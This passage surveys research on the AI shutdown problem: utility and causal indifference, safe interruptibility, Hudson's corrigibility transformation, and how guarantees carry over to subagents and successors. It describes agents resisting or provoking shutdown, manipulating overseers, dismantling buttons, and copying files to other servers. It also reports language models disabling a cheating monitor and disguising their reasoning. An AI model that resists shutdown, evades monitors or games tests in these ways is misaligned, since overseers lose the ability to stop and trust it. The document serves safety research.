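Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a button that the agent's first action can affect. In the example given earlier, where shutdown earned a fixed reward c, distracting the programmers paid whenever c was below 7.75. Their Theorem 1 is that such a threshold always exists. Let q be the probability of no press if the agent leaves the programmers alone, δ the amount by which manipulation changes that probability, χ its cost in normal utility, and v the value of normal operation after the manipulation. Preventing a press then pays if

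c < v − qχ/δ,

which here is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 is the matching result for causing a press, and the same algebra shows that this pays if

c > v + qχ/δ.

In the example, this gives the threshold of 10.25 for provoking them.

A fixed reward causes the same problem over longer periods. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. It gets 1 for each electric car. At each step, it can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, the agent lobbied for a later press. Holtman then tried seven rewards for an electric car built after the press. At 1.5 and below, the agent lobbied for a later press, at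 2.5 and above it lobbied for an earlier one, and at 2 it did not lobby.

A developer would need to know this exact number before switching the agent on. Holtman points out that if people chose the number when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about that choice too.

Thornley has proved a related result without assuming that the agent's preferences come from a utility function. As Thorstad presents it, an agent will reliably prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. One of Thornley's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad objects that an agent that cares about human preferences would not meet this assumption once a human had asked it to stop. For agents that do meet it,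 the outcomes with and without a press have to be balanced in some way to keep the agent from preventing or causing the press.

Soares and colleagues have the agent calculate the balance itself. Their combined utility function U equals U_N if there is no press and U_S + f(a1) if there is one, where the correction f(a1) depends only on the first action. They choose f so that, after any first action, the two cases have the same expected value:

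E[U_N | no press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1).

The left side is the average of U_N over everything the agent might observe if it takes the action a1 and nobody presses the button. Rearranging gives

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The first term compensates the agent for losing normal operation, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press of the shutdown button. The second term subtracts what the agent would gain from shutdown, so the agent has no reason to cause a press.

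The agent can calculate f without circularity, even though the expected values in this definition depend on the agent's second action, which depends on U, which includes f. Once someone has pressed the button, f(a1) is a fixed amount that is the same for every second action, so it cannot affect which one is best. The agent can therefore work out its best response to a press from U_S alone and then calculate f. This also proves Theorem 3: after a press, the agent acts exactly like a maximizer of U_S, so it shuts down.

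Theorem 4 concerns the agent's first action, a1. Let m be E[U_N | no press; a1] and P be the probability of a press after a1. The correction makes a1 worth m whether or not a press follows, so its total value is (1 − P) × m + P × m = m. The agent therefore ranks first actions by m alone and will not accept any loss of normal utility to change the chance of a press.

The table applies this to the example, with one shutdown reward that is too low (c = 3) and one that is too high (c = 12):

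| First action | Chance of a press | Normal value | Total if c = 3 | Total if c = 12 | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.5 | 10 | 6.5 | 11 | 10 |
| Distract | 0.1 | 9 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 9 |
| Provoke | 0.9 | 9 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 9 |

Without the correction, the agent distracts the programmers when c = 3 and provokes them when c = 12. With the correction, leaving them alone is best for any c. For example, when c = 3, f adds 7 to the shutdown reward if the agent has left them alone, and 6 if it has distracted or provoked them.

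In a longer interaction, the agent has to keep updating the correction. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. Normal operation is now worth more, so the agent would have a reason to prevent shutdown if it kept the old correction. The correction therefore needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history.

By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximizer would if it believed that nobody would press the button. If nobody does, it continues to maximize U_N. The agent can correctly forecast a 90% chance of a press and still choose this way, because the forecast cancels out. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a separate proposal, called ignorance, in which agents behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen, and notes that Armstrong later showed it to be equivalent to indifference in a certain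 sense. The drawback, which Soares and colleagues prove as Theorem 6, is that the agent will sacrifice nothing to remain able to shut down properly.

Theorem 4 does not determine which action the agent chooses when there is a tie. If distracting the programmers carried no penalty, its corrected total would also be 10, and the agent could choose either action. It could even base the choice on the forecast, distracting them only when a press was likely. Forecast invariance therefore also requires a tie-breaking rule that does not depend on the forecast, though an agent following such a rule might still distract the programmers every time.

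### Which environments the theorem covers

Written out in full, the quantity that the agent maximizes with its first action is

m = Σ p(o | no press; a1) × U_N(a1, o, a2),

where the sum covers every observation o without a press, and a2 is the agent's best second action after that observation. The formula contains neither the probability of a press nor anything that happens after one. For a given U_N and a given set of actions, the agent therefore ranks its first actions in the same way in any two environments that have, for every first action, the same distribution of observations given no press.

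The environments can differ in the overall chance of a press, in how much each action affects that chance, and in what the agent would see after a press. In terms of self-composition, the initial assumption is that the distributions match, and the assertion is that both copies choose the same first action.

For the correction to be defined, a press and no press must also both be possible after every first action. *Human Control* states this condition explicitly in its theorem about utility indifference. An action that makes a press impossible is the less serious violation, because although f(a1) is undefined, the agent would never receive it, and m is still defined. If an action makes a press certain, as a provocation that never fails would, there is no case without a press to average over, so m is undefined, which is Armstrong's division by zero again.

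The condition on observations excludes some comparisons that might look like fair tests. Suppose a delivery agent chooses between a highway and a back road, and then sees a traffic report and whether anyone has pressed the button. The highway is blocked on half of all days. It is worth 10 when clear and 0 when blocked, while the back road is always worth 6. One overseer presses the button on a random half of days. Another presses it on exactly the days when the highway is blocked.

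The forecast is 50% with either overseer, but the agent chooses differently. With the random overseer, the highway is blocked on half of the days without a press, so it is worth 5 on average and the agent takes the back road. With the overseer who watches the traffic, the highway is always clear on days without a press, so it is worth 10 and the agent takes it. This does not violate forecast invariance, because the environments differ in what the absence of a press reveals about the traffic. But a tester who raised the forecast by making an overseer quicker to press on bad days would also change what the absence of a press reveals, and might wrongly conclude that the agent was reacting to the forecast. An agent may also be able to link presses to other events itself, as Soares and colleagues show with a coin toss.

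### An incentive to avoid the button

Utility indifference can also fail if the correction applies too late. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies small games in which an AI system tries to learn what a human values, but there is a 10% chance that its programmers made a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the error leads to an outcome worth −50 to the human, which lowers the human's average result by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value however the human plays.

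Carey then added a shutdown command that the system was hard-coded to obey. This raised the human's expected value to 0.9, because the human could stop a faulty system before it did harm. However, the system could receive the command only in certain "button states". When Carey gave the system a way around the button state, a faulty system used it, and the expected value became negative again.

A naive version of utility indifference is meant to fix this by giving the system, when it shuts down, the utility it would have expected from the button state onward. The system is then indifferent to shutdown once it reaches the button state, but not to whether it reaches that state. Suppose it expects a utility of 10 after reaching the button state, whether or not the human stops it. If it expects 9.9 from avoiding the button state, it goes there and the human can stop it. If it expects 10.1 from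 avoiding the button state, it does so, and the human has no strategy that gives a positive expected result. Carey considers a small gain from avoidance just as realistic as a small loss, because the system might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources.

The system would avoid the button state for the extra 0.1 whatever the chance of a shutdown command, so it meets forecast invariance while making itself impossible to stop. The correction term f(a1) does not prevent this. By Theorem 4, an agent will dismantle its button for parts if doing so is worth slightly more in normal operation. The earlier argument that a forecast-invariant maximizer leaves the wire alone works only if cutting the wire has a downside and no benefit besides preventing shutdown.

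Carey also considers giving the system as much reward as it would have received by avoiding shutdown altogether. If this keeps the system exactly indifferent, its preferences often don't determine what it does. The designers could have it defer to the human whenever it is indifferent, but then it would defer whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of making it autonomous. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

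### Learning with and without interruptions

The agents described so far start with a forecast. An agent that learns by trial and error may instead learn to avoid places or actions that tend to come before an interruption. For these agents, the relevant comparison is between what they learn when people interrupt them and what they would learn without interruptions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the standard example. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The designers want it to go outside because that work matters more. But if the robot treats the interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors.

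Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behavior. The agent normally follows its own policy, which they call the base policy, but during an interruption it follows one the designers chose, such as standing still. The agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, the base policy it learns despite the interruptions becomes as good as the best policy for the task without them. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy. Because the definition concerns the long run, no pair of finite training logs can show that an agent violates it.

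Whether an agent meets the definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two common learning methods that store a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, representing the total reward the agent expects to follow. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. After the agent takes action a in situation s, receives a reward r and arrives in situation s′, each method moves Q(s, a) toward a target:

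- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′);
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

Orseau and Armstrong show why this matters with a small example in which the discount factor γ is 0.5. At the start, the agent can earn 0.9 by staying where it is or 1 by moving to an exposed position. It can also earn 1 at each step there, unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is better because it earns a discounted total of 2, compared with 1.8 for always staying. If interruptions occur at least half the time in the exposed position, moving has an expected total of at most 1.75, so staying is better.

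Q-learning's estimate for the move stays at 2. An interruption lowers its estimate for the forced action, but its estimate for the move depends on the best action in the exposed position, which hasn't changed. Sarsa's estimate for the move depends on the action that came next, which was often the forced one, so it learns to stay at the start and never gets interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, given enough exploration, and that Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by calculating the target with an action drawn from the base policy, even if an interruption forced a different one.

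The online encyclopedia Arbital, in its article on utility indifference, attributes this result to Q-learning's assumption that it will always take the best action, which prevents it from learning to expect an interruption. The article argues that a more general AI would probably understand that being switched off means achieving less of its goal. Unlike Q-learning, Soares and colleagues' agent can forecast shutdown accurately and cancel out the forecast's effect on its choice. Orseau and Armstrong proved that an idealized agent able to learn any deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible, so learning ability alone does not make an agent resist interruption. However, as the Arbital article points out, they did not consider agents that can modify themselves.

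The proofs of safe interruptibility also let an agent ignore some interruptions, as long as the proportion it obeys eventually approaches 100%. An agent that obeyed every interruption from the beginning might never explore enough to learn the task. In one permitted schedule, the proportion ignored after t steps is 1/log t, which is still about 7% after a million steps. Each ignored interruption violates halt on receipt. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the proportion ignored could fall faster.

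When several agents learn in the same environment, one can learn from another's interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front and Bob's behind. The cars earn rewards for speed and a penalty for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, accepting the penalty, because this keeps Adam from slowing both cars down even though his brake still works.

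The definition for a single agent doesn't carry over, because the best policy for each car depends on what the other does, and many learning methods have no guarantee of reaching a best policy at all. El Mhamdi and colleagues compare individual updates instead. Besides enough exploration, they require that

P(next Q | current Q, s, a, θ) = P(next Q | current Q, s, a),

where Q stands for the agents' tables of estimates and θ for the probability that an agent obeys an interruption. In other words, once we know the current estimates, the situation and the action, knowing how often interruptions take effect tells us nothing more about the next estimates. Q-learning meets this requirement if every agent can see what all the others do. Bob's car then records that Adam's car braked, and what followed, in the same way whether the braking was forced or not. Standard Sarsa does not qualify, because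 its updates use the next action, which may have been forced.

If each agent sees only its own actions, even Q-learning can fail, because the results of an action by Bob's car depend on how often Adam brakes. El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by having the agents detect interruptions and remove the affected experiences from their training data. Interruptions can still change how often each situation occurs, even when every update meets the requirement. If the agents could settle into several stable patterns of behavior, interruptions may push them toward one of those patterns.

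Training can also aim at indifference directly. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one such world, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary learner often presses the button to collect more coins. A fully neutral agent makes both lengths equally likely, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for safety. Some of that sacrifice is unavoidable, since any agent that doesn't try to delay its shutdown gives up whatever it could have done with the extra time.

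Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. If a robot is switched off at 2 a.m. every night, its designers want it to accept this and to plan its work so that the interruption does little damage. A robot that puts down its load at 1:55 because shutdown is coming is acting on a forecast, so it violates forecast invariance.

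## Preparing for shutdown and building subagents that obey

Forecast invariance forbids an agent from adjusting its preparations to the chance of shutdown, but it neither requires nor forbids preparation itself. For example, a robot that puts down its load at 1:55 every night, whatever the shutdown schedule, meets the requirement. Whether an agent prepares depends on how it weighs what would happen with and without a shutdown signal.

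### Two actions and three decision rules

Soares and colleagues describe an agent about to start a construction project in which software it writes will control all the heavy machinery. The agent can make the effort to write code that halts the machines safely when someone presses the shutdown button, or it can leave that code out.

Suppose that leaving it out (action A) is worth 10 under U_N, the utility function for normal operation, and −100 under U_S, the utility function for shutdown, because the machines would keep running. Writing the extra code (action B) is worth 9 under U_N and 0 under U_S. Neither action affects p, the probability that someone presses the button. Three decision rules then value the actions as follows:

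| Decision rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by probability | 10 − 110p | 9 − 9p | A if p is below 1/101, B if it is above |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 9 | A for every p |
| Causal indifference, equal weights | 10 − 100 = −90 | 9 + 0 = 9 | B for every p |

An ordinary agent weights the two outcomes by their probabilities, so A is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p. The agent starts to prepare once the chance of a press exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. This behavior is sensible, but it violates forecast invariance.

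An agent with utility indifference never prepares for shutdown, because the correction term makes up for whatever utility it would lose after a press. For A, the correction is 10 − (−100) = 110, which turns the −100 into 10. For B, it is 9 − 0 = 9, which turns the 0 into 9. The agent therefore counts A as worth 10 and B as worth 9 even if someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove the general result in their Theorem 6. If A is better than B by ε under U_N, and worse by δ in expected U_S after a press, the agent prefers A, however small ε is and however large δ is. Such an agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep its machines, its new processes or its rewritten code able to shut down.

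Causal indifference adds the value of normal operation and the value of shutdown using fixed weights, which are equal here, so it chooses B even if a press is almost impossible. Like utility indifference, it makes the same choice for every p. Both rules therefore meet forecast invariance in this example, but only causal indifference prepares for shutdown.

Forecast invariance is therefore compatible with preparation. Preparing conflicts instead with the fifth desideratum, that the agent should otherwise maximize U_N. If this means acting exactly as a U_N maximizer would if there were no button, the agent has to choose A, since A is worth more whenever nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues saw the same tension for the fourth desideratum, which concerns subagents that obey, and asked how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behavior. They point out that it shouldn't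 be willing to give up any amount, because it might then spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down.

The weights in causal indifference act as a permanent forecast of shutdown. If the shutdown case has weight w and the normal case has weight 1 − w, A is worth 10 − 110w and B is worth 9 − 9w. These are the ordinary agent's formulas with w in place of p, so the agent always prepares if w exceeds 1/101 and never does otherwise. An agent with equal weights therefore gives up a unit of normal value each time, which is wasteful when the true chance of a press is one in a million. For the robot that people switch off at 2 a.m., the designers would have to build the schedule into the weights by giving a signal at that hour more weight than one at noon.

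### Imposing both values of the signal

*Human Control* credits causal indifference to work by Taylor in 2016 and writes it as a short algorithm. As before, H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, H = 1 means that they do not, and do(...) means that someone imposes the value from outside. The agent compares complete plans, each of which consists of a first action and a rule for responding to what follows:

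1. For each plan, suppose that someone imposes H = 1, and calculate the expected value of U_N.
2. For the same plan, suppose that someone imposes H = 0, and calculate the expected value of U_S.
3. Choose the plan with the highest sum, E[U_N | do(H = 1)] + E[U_S | do(H = 0)].

The sum does not include the probability of a request. A plan that includes persuading the overseer gains nothing by influencing the request, because the calculation overrides that influence in both steps.

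Utility indifference considers only the cases where nobody presses the button, while causal indifference imposes "no press" on every case. In the delivery example, the highway is worth 10 when clear and 0 when blocked, and the back road is always worth 6. If the overseer presses the button exactly when the highway is blocked, a utility-indifferent agent treats the highway as always clear. A causally indifferent agent supposes that nobody presses on any day, including days when the highway is blocked, so it values the highway at 5 on average. If the two routes are equally good under U_S, it therefore takes the back road, both with this overseer and with one who presses at random.

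*Human Control* proves a guarantee for the case where U_S is 0 if the agent and all its subagents have shut down and −k if any of them is still running. For a large enough k, the chosen plan obeys an imposed request with probability 1, keeps the human vigilant, and is "cautious", meaning that shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would have no reason to stop it.

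Obedient plans score higher than disobedient ones when k is large enough. Let η be the largest absolute value that the expected value of U_N can have. A plan that leaves something running with probability d after an imposed request scores at most η − kd, and a plan that always obeys scores at least −η. The obedient plan therefore scores higher whenever k is greater than 2η/d. This model has only finitely many plans, so a single k is large enough to rule out all the disobedient ones.

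This requires only that at least one plan obeys. The comparable theorem for utility indifference has a much stronger condition, that obedience remains possible after every first action the agent might choose. Causal indifference doesn't need the stronger condition because the agent loses k if its first action destroys the ability to shut down. The same penalty deters an agent from dismantling its button for a gain of 0.1 in normal operation. If someone imposes the shutdown request at the overseer's end and the missing parts keep it from having any effect, the plan loses k.

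The theorem's other assumption is that, for every large enough k, the best plan is cautious and keeps the human vigilant. These are two of the three parts of the conclusion, so the theorem proves only the third, obedience. *Human Control* gives an example where the assumption fails. A human prefers shutdown half the time and, if left alone, requests it exactly when they prefer it. A manipulated human may fail to ask. Manipulation also scores well under the AI's normal objective, regardless of its effect on the request. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the human and then follow the human's instructions. When the human wanted shutdown but failed to request it, the result is worth −4 to them. The average is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down. Causal indifference removes one motive for manipulation, but the agent can still have others.

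It can also give the agent a motive to interfere with people. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes humans who try to press the button, find that it won't go down, and resort to bombs. This hardly ever happens in reality, but the agent has to consider it when supposing that a button people want to press stays unpressed. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the bombing in advance, for example by manipulating the humans psychologically. The post attributes the problem to the agent ignoring most of the likely situations, which gives it strange beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. Telling the humans not to use bombs if the button fails might help, but the post calls that solution brittle and unrealistic.

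### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) replaces the imaginary intervention with a real option to refuse shutdown. The agent also gets a goal that gives it a reason not to refuse.

Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal. A goal consists of a reward function and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. It is corrigible if the set of best actions would stay the same even if updates sent through designated channels had no effect. Like forecast invariance, this compares a world where shutdown can happen with one where it can't, although Hudson compares the best actions for a goal rather than the actions of a particular agent. The transformation turns nearly any goal into a corrigible one:

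1. Attach a choice to every action: refuse any update that arrives during it, or accept.
2. For each action, predict the total reward under the original goal if the agent takes the action, refuses any update and keeps pursuing that goal.
3. Pay the agent this predicted total immediately, whether it refuses or accepts, and add a small bonus if it accepts.
4. Set the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares only about the immediate payment.

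Hudson's example is an agent on a grid whose direct route to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A detour takes it past a button that disables such requests. To put numbers on it, suppose that reaching the target directly is worth 10, that the detour reduces this to 9, that the request comes half the time, and that the bonus is 0.1:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
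|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9.1 |
| Direct route, accept | 5 | 10.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If the designers took away the option to refuse, it would take the detour. Under the transformed goal, it goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown. It also has no reason to provoke a request, because it receives the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request comes.

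Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and loses no performance as long as no update is requested. The proof assumes that the original goal does not value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake, and that an action has the same effects whatever goal motivated it. The agent might perform better, since it no longer spends resources on avoiding updates.

The argument assumes that the agent loses nothing by refusing a request. If the overseers would respond to a refusal by cutting the power, the prediction in step 2 includes the power cut, and the agent again has a reason to keep them from sending a request. Much the same problem arises with the bombs. Hudson also notes that the agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and recommends setting up the channels so that disrupting them causes the agent at least a slight loss.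 If blocking the channels brings a small gain in normal operation, the transformed goal favors blocking them.

The basic transformation also doesn't make an agent prepare for shutdown. In the construction example, the prediction in step 2 assumes that the agent refuses to shut down, so the calculation never includes the −100. The agent values A at 10 and B at 9 and adds the same bonus to both, so it leaves out the shutdown code whatever the forecast. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect of actions it takes for other reasons, and suggests adding separate incentives for conservative behavior.

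Hudson extends the transformation to subagents and successors. It lets the agent refuse updates to itself and to every agent descended from it, which removes the advantage of building descendants that resist updates. The designers then penalize any action that creates an agent without a goal of the same kind. The penalty exceeds the difference in value between the best and worst available actions, so no gain in performance can outweigh it. If A incurs the penalty, the agent chooses B at every forecast.

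The extension assumes that the designers already know which actions create disobedient agents. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would miss the construction software if the agent wrote it by hand. Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies here too, since an agent that still had a motive to build disobedient helpers would look for ways to build them that the list omits. Hudson's answer is to remove the motive first, but the power to refuse updates doesn't remove the agent's motive to avoid the effort of writing the extra code.

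Hudson also defines a stronger requirement that rules out the causally indifferent agent's kind of preparation. A goal is interruptible if it is corrigible and its best actions stay the same whatever happens after an update cuts an action short. The causally indifferent agent writes the shutdown code because of what the machines would otherwise do after a press. If someone fitted the machines with an independent brake, A would be worth 10 and 0, and the agent would switch to A. Its choice depends on what follows a shutdown, so its goal isn't interruptible, even though the agent ignores the forecast. Hudson proves that, with a rich enough set of actions, an interruptible goal can reward an agent only for choosing an action in a given situation, not for the action's outcome. The designers of such an agent have to decide themselves which preparations are worthwhile and build them into the reward,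 as with the penalty on disobedient subagents.

The experiments test the basic transformation. In a version of the grid with one designated and one undesignated shutdown tile, the agent should disable only the undesignated one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did so. Agents trained by a standard method almost never did, even when Hudson rewarded them for updates or hard-coded them to accept updates. In another experiment, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, this rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated about 92% of the time,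 as the goal of passing the tests required. Since the goal came from the prompt, the result shows that these models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, which is easier than acquiring one in training.

### Successors with fewer possible runs

When an agent builds a successor, a developer may want to know which guarantees carry over. The easiest case is a successor that can do only what the original could have done, a relation programmers call refinement. They start with a specification that leaves some choices open and settle them step by step until they have a working program. Each version permits a subset of the runs that the previous one permitted.

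Clarkson and Schneider proved that such a successor keeps every trace property and every 2-safety property of the original. If every run of the original satisfies a trace property, so does every run of the successor, because the successor's runs are a subset of the original's. If a pair of the successor's runs violated a 2-safety property, the original could produce the same pair, so it would violate the property too. Therefore, if the original always halts when it receives the signal, or always acts the same until the signal arrives, the successor does too.

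Refinement can fail to preserve availability, because availability requires certain runs to be possible and refinement may remove them. The same thing happens in an example from Clarkson and Schneider, where a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The system stops protecting the secret if a programmer refines it to always output the secret bit.

For shutdown, suppose an agent may close its signal channel for maintenance in any hour and reopen it in any later hour. At every point, a signal can still arrive, because the agent may open the channel and the overseer may then press the button. It is also possible that no signal arrives, so the agent meets availability. Its successor closes the channel every hour. The original could have done this too, so the successor has no new runs. The successor never receives a signal, so it trivially meets the condition of halting whenever it receives one.

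The developer can prevent this by replacing availability with a stricter requirement on single runs, such as "the channel is open for at least one minute in every hour". That is a trace property, so any successor whose runs are a subset of the original agent's also satisfies it. As long as the overseer remains free to press or not to press during that minute, both outcomes also remain possible. This follows from the definitions and is not a published result. The stricter requirement also restricts the original agent, which can no longer close the channel for a whole day.

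Two systems rarely have the same internal states, so "a subset of the runs" needs interpretation. Clarkson and Schneider mention a queue that a later version of a program stores as an array. To compare the versions, the programmer uses a function that translates each run of the new version into the terms of the old one. For an agent and its successor, the translation might keep only messages, movements and payments. It would then drop any difference that appears only in the internal calculations, such as whether the successor has started to model its overseer.

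A more serious limit is that developers usually build a successor to do more than the original, so it has new runs, and these can violate any of the requirements. A single new run in which the successor ignores a signal breaks obedience. A new run can also be harmless by itself but violate a 2-safety property when compared with an old one. For example, the successor might start copying its files to a second server only on evenings when someone has scheduled a shutdown. The proofs about the original don't cover the new behavior, so the developer has to check the successor again.

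### Agents joined to subagents

An agent that creates a subagent keeps running beside it, so we have to consider what the two systems do together. Even for simple obedience, a guarantee that holds for each agent separately may not ensure that both shut down. Suppose a subagent takes orders only from its parent agent, and each agent halts at its next action after receiving a signal. If the overseer signals the parent, the parent halts without passing the order on. Both agents satisfy the "halt on receipt" property, but the subagent keeps working because the signal never reaches it.

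*Human Control* counts this as disobedience, because its shutdown variable S covers both the agent and its subagents. To obey in this sense, the parent has to relay the order before it halts, which is a reason to allow more than one action before the deadline. An evaluator also has to know which systems count as subagents. *Human Control* notes that switching off a system may achieve little if it has outsourced its work to others, and suggests that, ideally, shutdown should end the agent's influence on the world and return control to the user.

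Requirements that compare runs can fail in a less obvious way when two systems interact. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld study two versions of noninterference. Under the progress-insensitive version, secrets must not change a program's public output, but they may determine whether the program gets stuck. Many practical security tools enforce this version because it accepts more programs with loops. Under the progress-sensitive version, secrets also must not affect whether public output continues.

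Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that two systems can each meet the progress-insensitive version but violate it when run side by side, if both keep getting turns to run. In a made-up example, one program sends the message "ready" if a secret bit is 0 and gets stuck if it is 1. It meets the definition because its two runs never contain different messages at the same place; one just stops early. A second program prints "waiting" over and over until it receives "ready", and then prints "done". It also meets the definition, since it knows no secrets. Run together, they eventually print "done" if the secret is 0 and print "waiting" forever if it is 1. The pair violates the definition because the second program turns the first one's silence into a difference in output.

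The condition about turns matters because a scheduler that could freeze either program forever would hide the difference. The output might then stop after a few "waiting" messages whatever the secret was, and each run would again have a counterpart that merely stops early. Real systems usually give every program a turn, so the possibility of such a freeze offers little protection.

When an agent has a subagent, the prospect of shutdown plays the role of the secret. Suppose an agent stops working when it sees the overseer walking toward the button. The agent satisfies a definition that ignores pauses, because its run when the overseer comes is the beginning of its run when nobody comes. Its subagent can't see the overseer, but it copies both agents' files to another server whenever an hour passes without a message from the agent. Tested alone, the subagent always acts the same when given the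 same messages. Together, however, the two agents copy their files only when the overseer is coming.

Rafnsson and Sabelfeld find that the progress-sensitive version still holds when systems that satisfy it run together, whether or not each is guaranteed a turn. Under the corresponding shutdown requirement, a pause counts as behavior, so the agent that stops when it sees the overseer fails even without subagents. A developer who wants to allow such pauses has to test the agent and its subagent as a single system, by running the pair alongside a copy of itself.

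## Requiring that the agent not influence the signal

An agent can obey every signal it receives and still determine through its earlier actions whether a signal is sent, as the persuader in the four-agent example does. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would score as fully compliant on their tests. They suggest that future tests put the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where agents could tamper with it. The simplest way to rule out the persuader is to require that nothing the agent does affects the signal.

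### The strict requirement

In the three-step model, let p(Press ; a) be the probability that the programmers press the button after the agent takes the first action a. Strict non-influence requires that this probability be the same for every action the agent could take:

p(Press ; a) = p(Press ; a′) for all a and a′ in A1.

In the earlier example, the programmers press with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves them alone, 0.1 if it distracts them and 0.9 if it provokes them. The requirement fails whichever action the agent picks, because the formula describes how the programmers respond to each action and doesn't include the agent's choice. An agent that always leaves the programmers alone therefore fails just as one that always distracts them does. A developer could meet the requirement only by changing the programmers or by removing some of the agent's options.

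The agent's own runs can't settle the matter either, because a deterministic agent takes only one first action and the tester has to impose the alternatives. In the eight-line program, this means turning the first line into an input, setting `a1` to `work` in one copy and `persuade` in the other, setting b to 1 in both, and asserting that `sent` ends up equal. It ends up as 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second. This is a 2-safety property of the overseer and the wire, and the agent has dropped out of it. (As before, this applies the security definitions to a toy program and is not a published result.)

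The tester also has to choose which signal to compare. Cutting the wire doesn't change `sent`, so the wire-cutter's action passes a comparison with `work` unless the tester compares `received`.

Comparing pairs of runs is stricter than comparing probabilities. The contrarian agent persuades the overseer to do the opposite of what they first wanted. If the overseer first wants to stop the agent half the time, the signal is sent half the time whether or not the agent intervenes, so the probabilities match. The doubled program still detects the influence, because `sent` differs between the copies for each value of b.

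The definition of a shutdown problem in *Human Control* assumes that the AI can influence the human's request. It requires a chain of possible causes from the AI's first decision to the human's request, then to the AI's second decision, the shutdown and the human's utility. The first decision can stand for everything the AI did before a given moment, so the influence may have built up over a long time. Strict non-influence would remove the link between the first decision and the request.

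### Why a watchful overseer violates it

For most overseers worth having, that link can't be broken. The following argument combines the strict requirement with the ordinary purpose of a shutdown button, and is likewise not a published result:

1. The overseer is more likely to press the button when the agent's behavior looks harmful than when it looks harmless.
2. What the overseer sees depends on what the agent does.
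3. The agent has at least one available action that would look harmful and one that would look harmless.
4. Therefore the probability of a press differs between those two actions, and strict non-influence fails.

Suppose the overseer presses the shutdown button with probability 0.9 on seeing harmful behavior and 0.05 otherwise. Strict non-influence requires these probabilities to be equal, but the overseer is useful because they differ. The requirement holds for a timer, a coin toss and the quantum measurement that Armstrong recommended, because none of these responds to anything the agent does.

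Premise 1 fails for an overseer who presses the button for other reasons, such as monthly maintenance, or who decides by inspecting the agent's code before the agent starts. In the second case, the signal depends on how the developers built the agent but not on how the agent acts, so strict non-influence is compatible with some useful oversight. But it rules out the purpose that Soares and colleagues give the button, which is to let programmers stop a system that behaves undesirably.

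Negligent overseers also make premise 1 false. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that humans may have trouble assessing an advanced AI and may be tempted to keep benefiting from it when they should shut it down. An overseer who would never press the button, whatever happened, satisfies strict non-influence.

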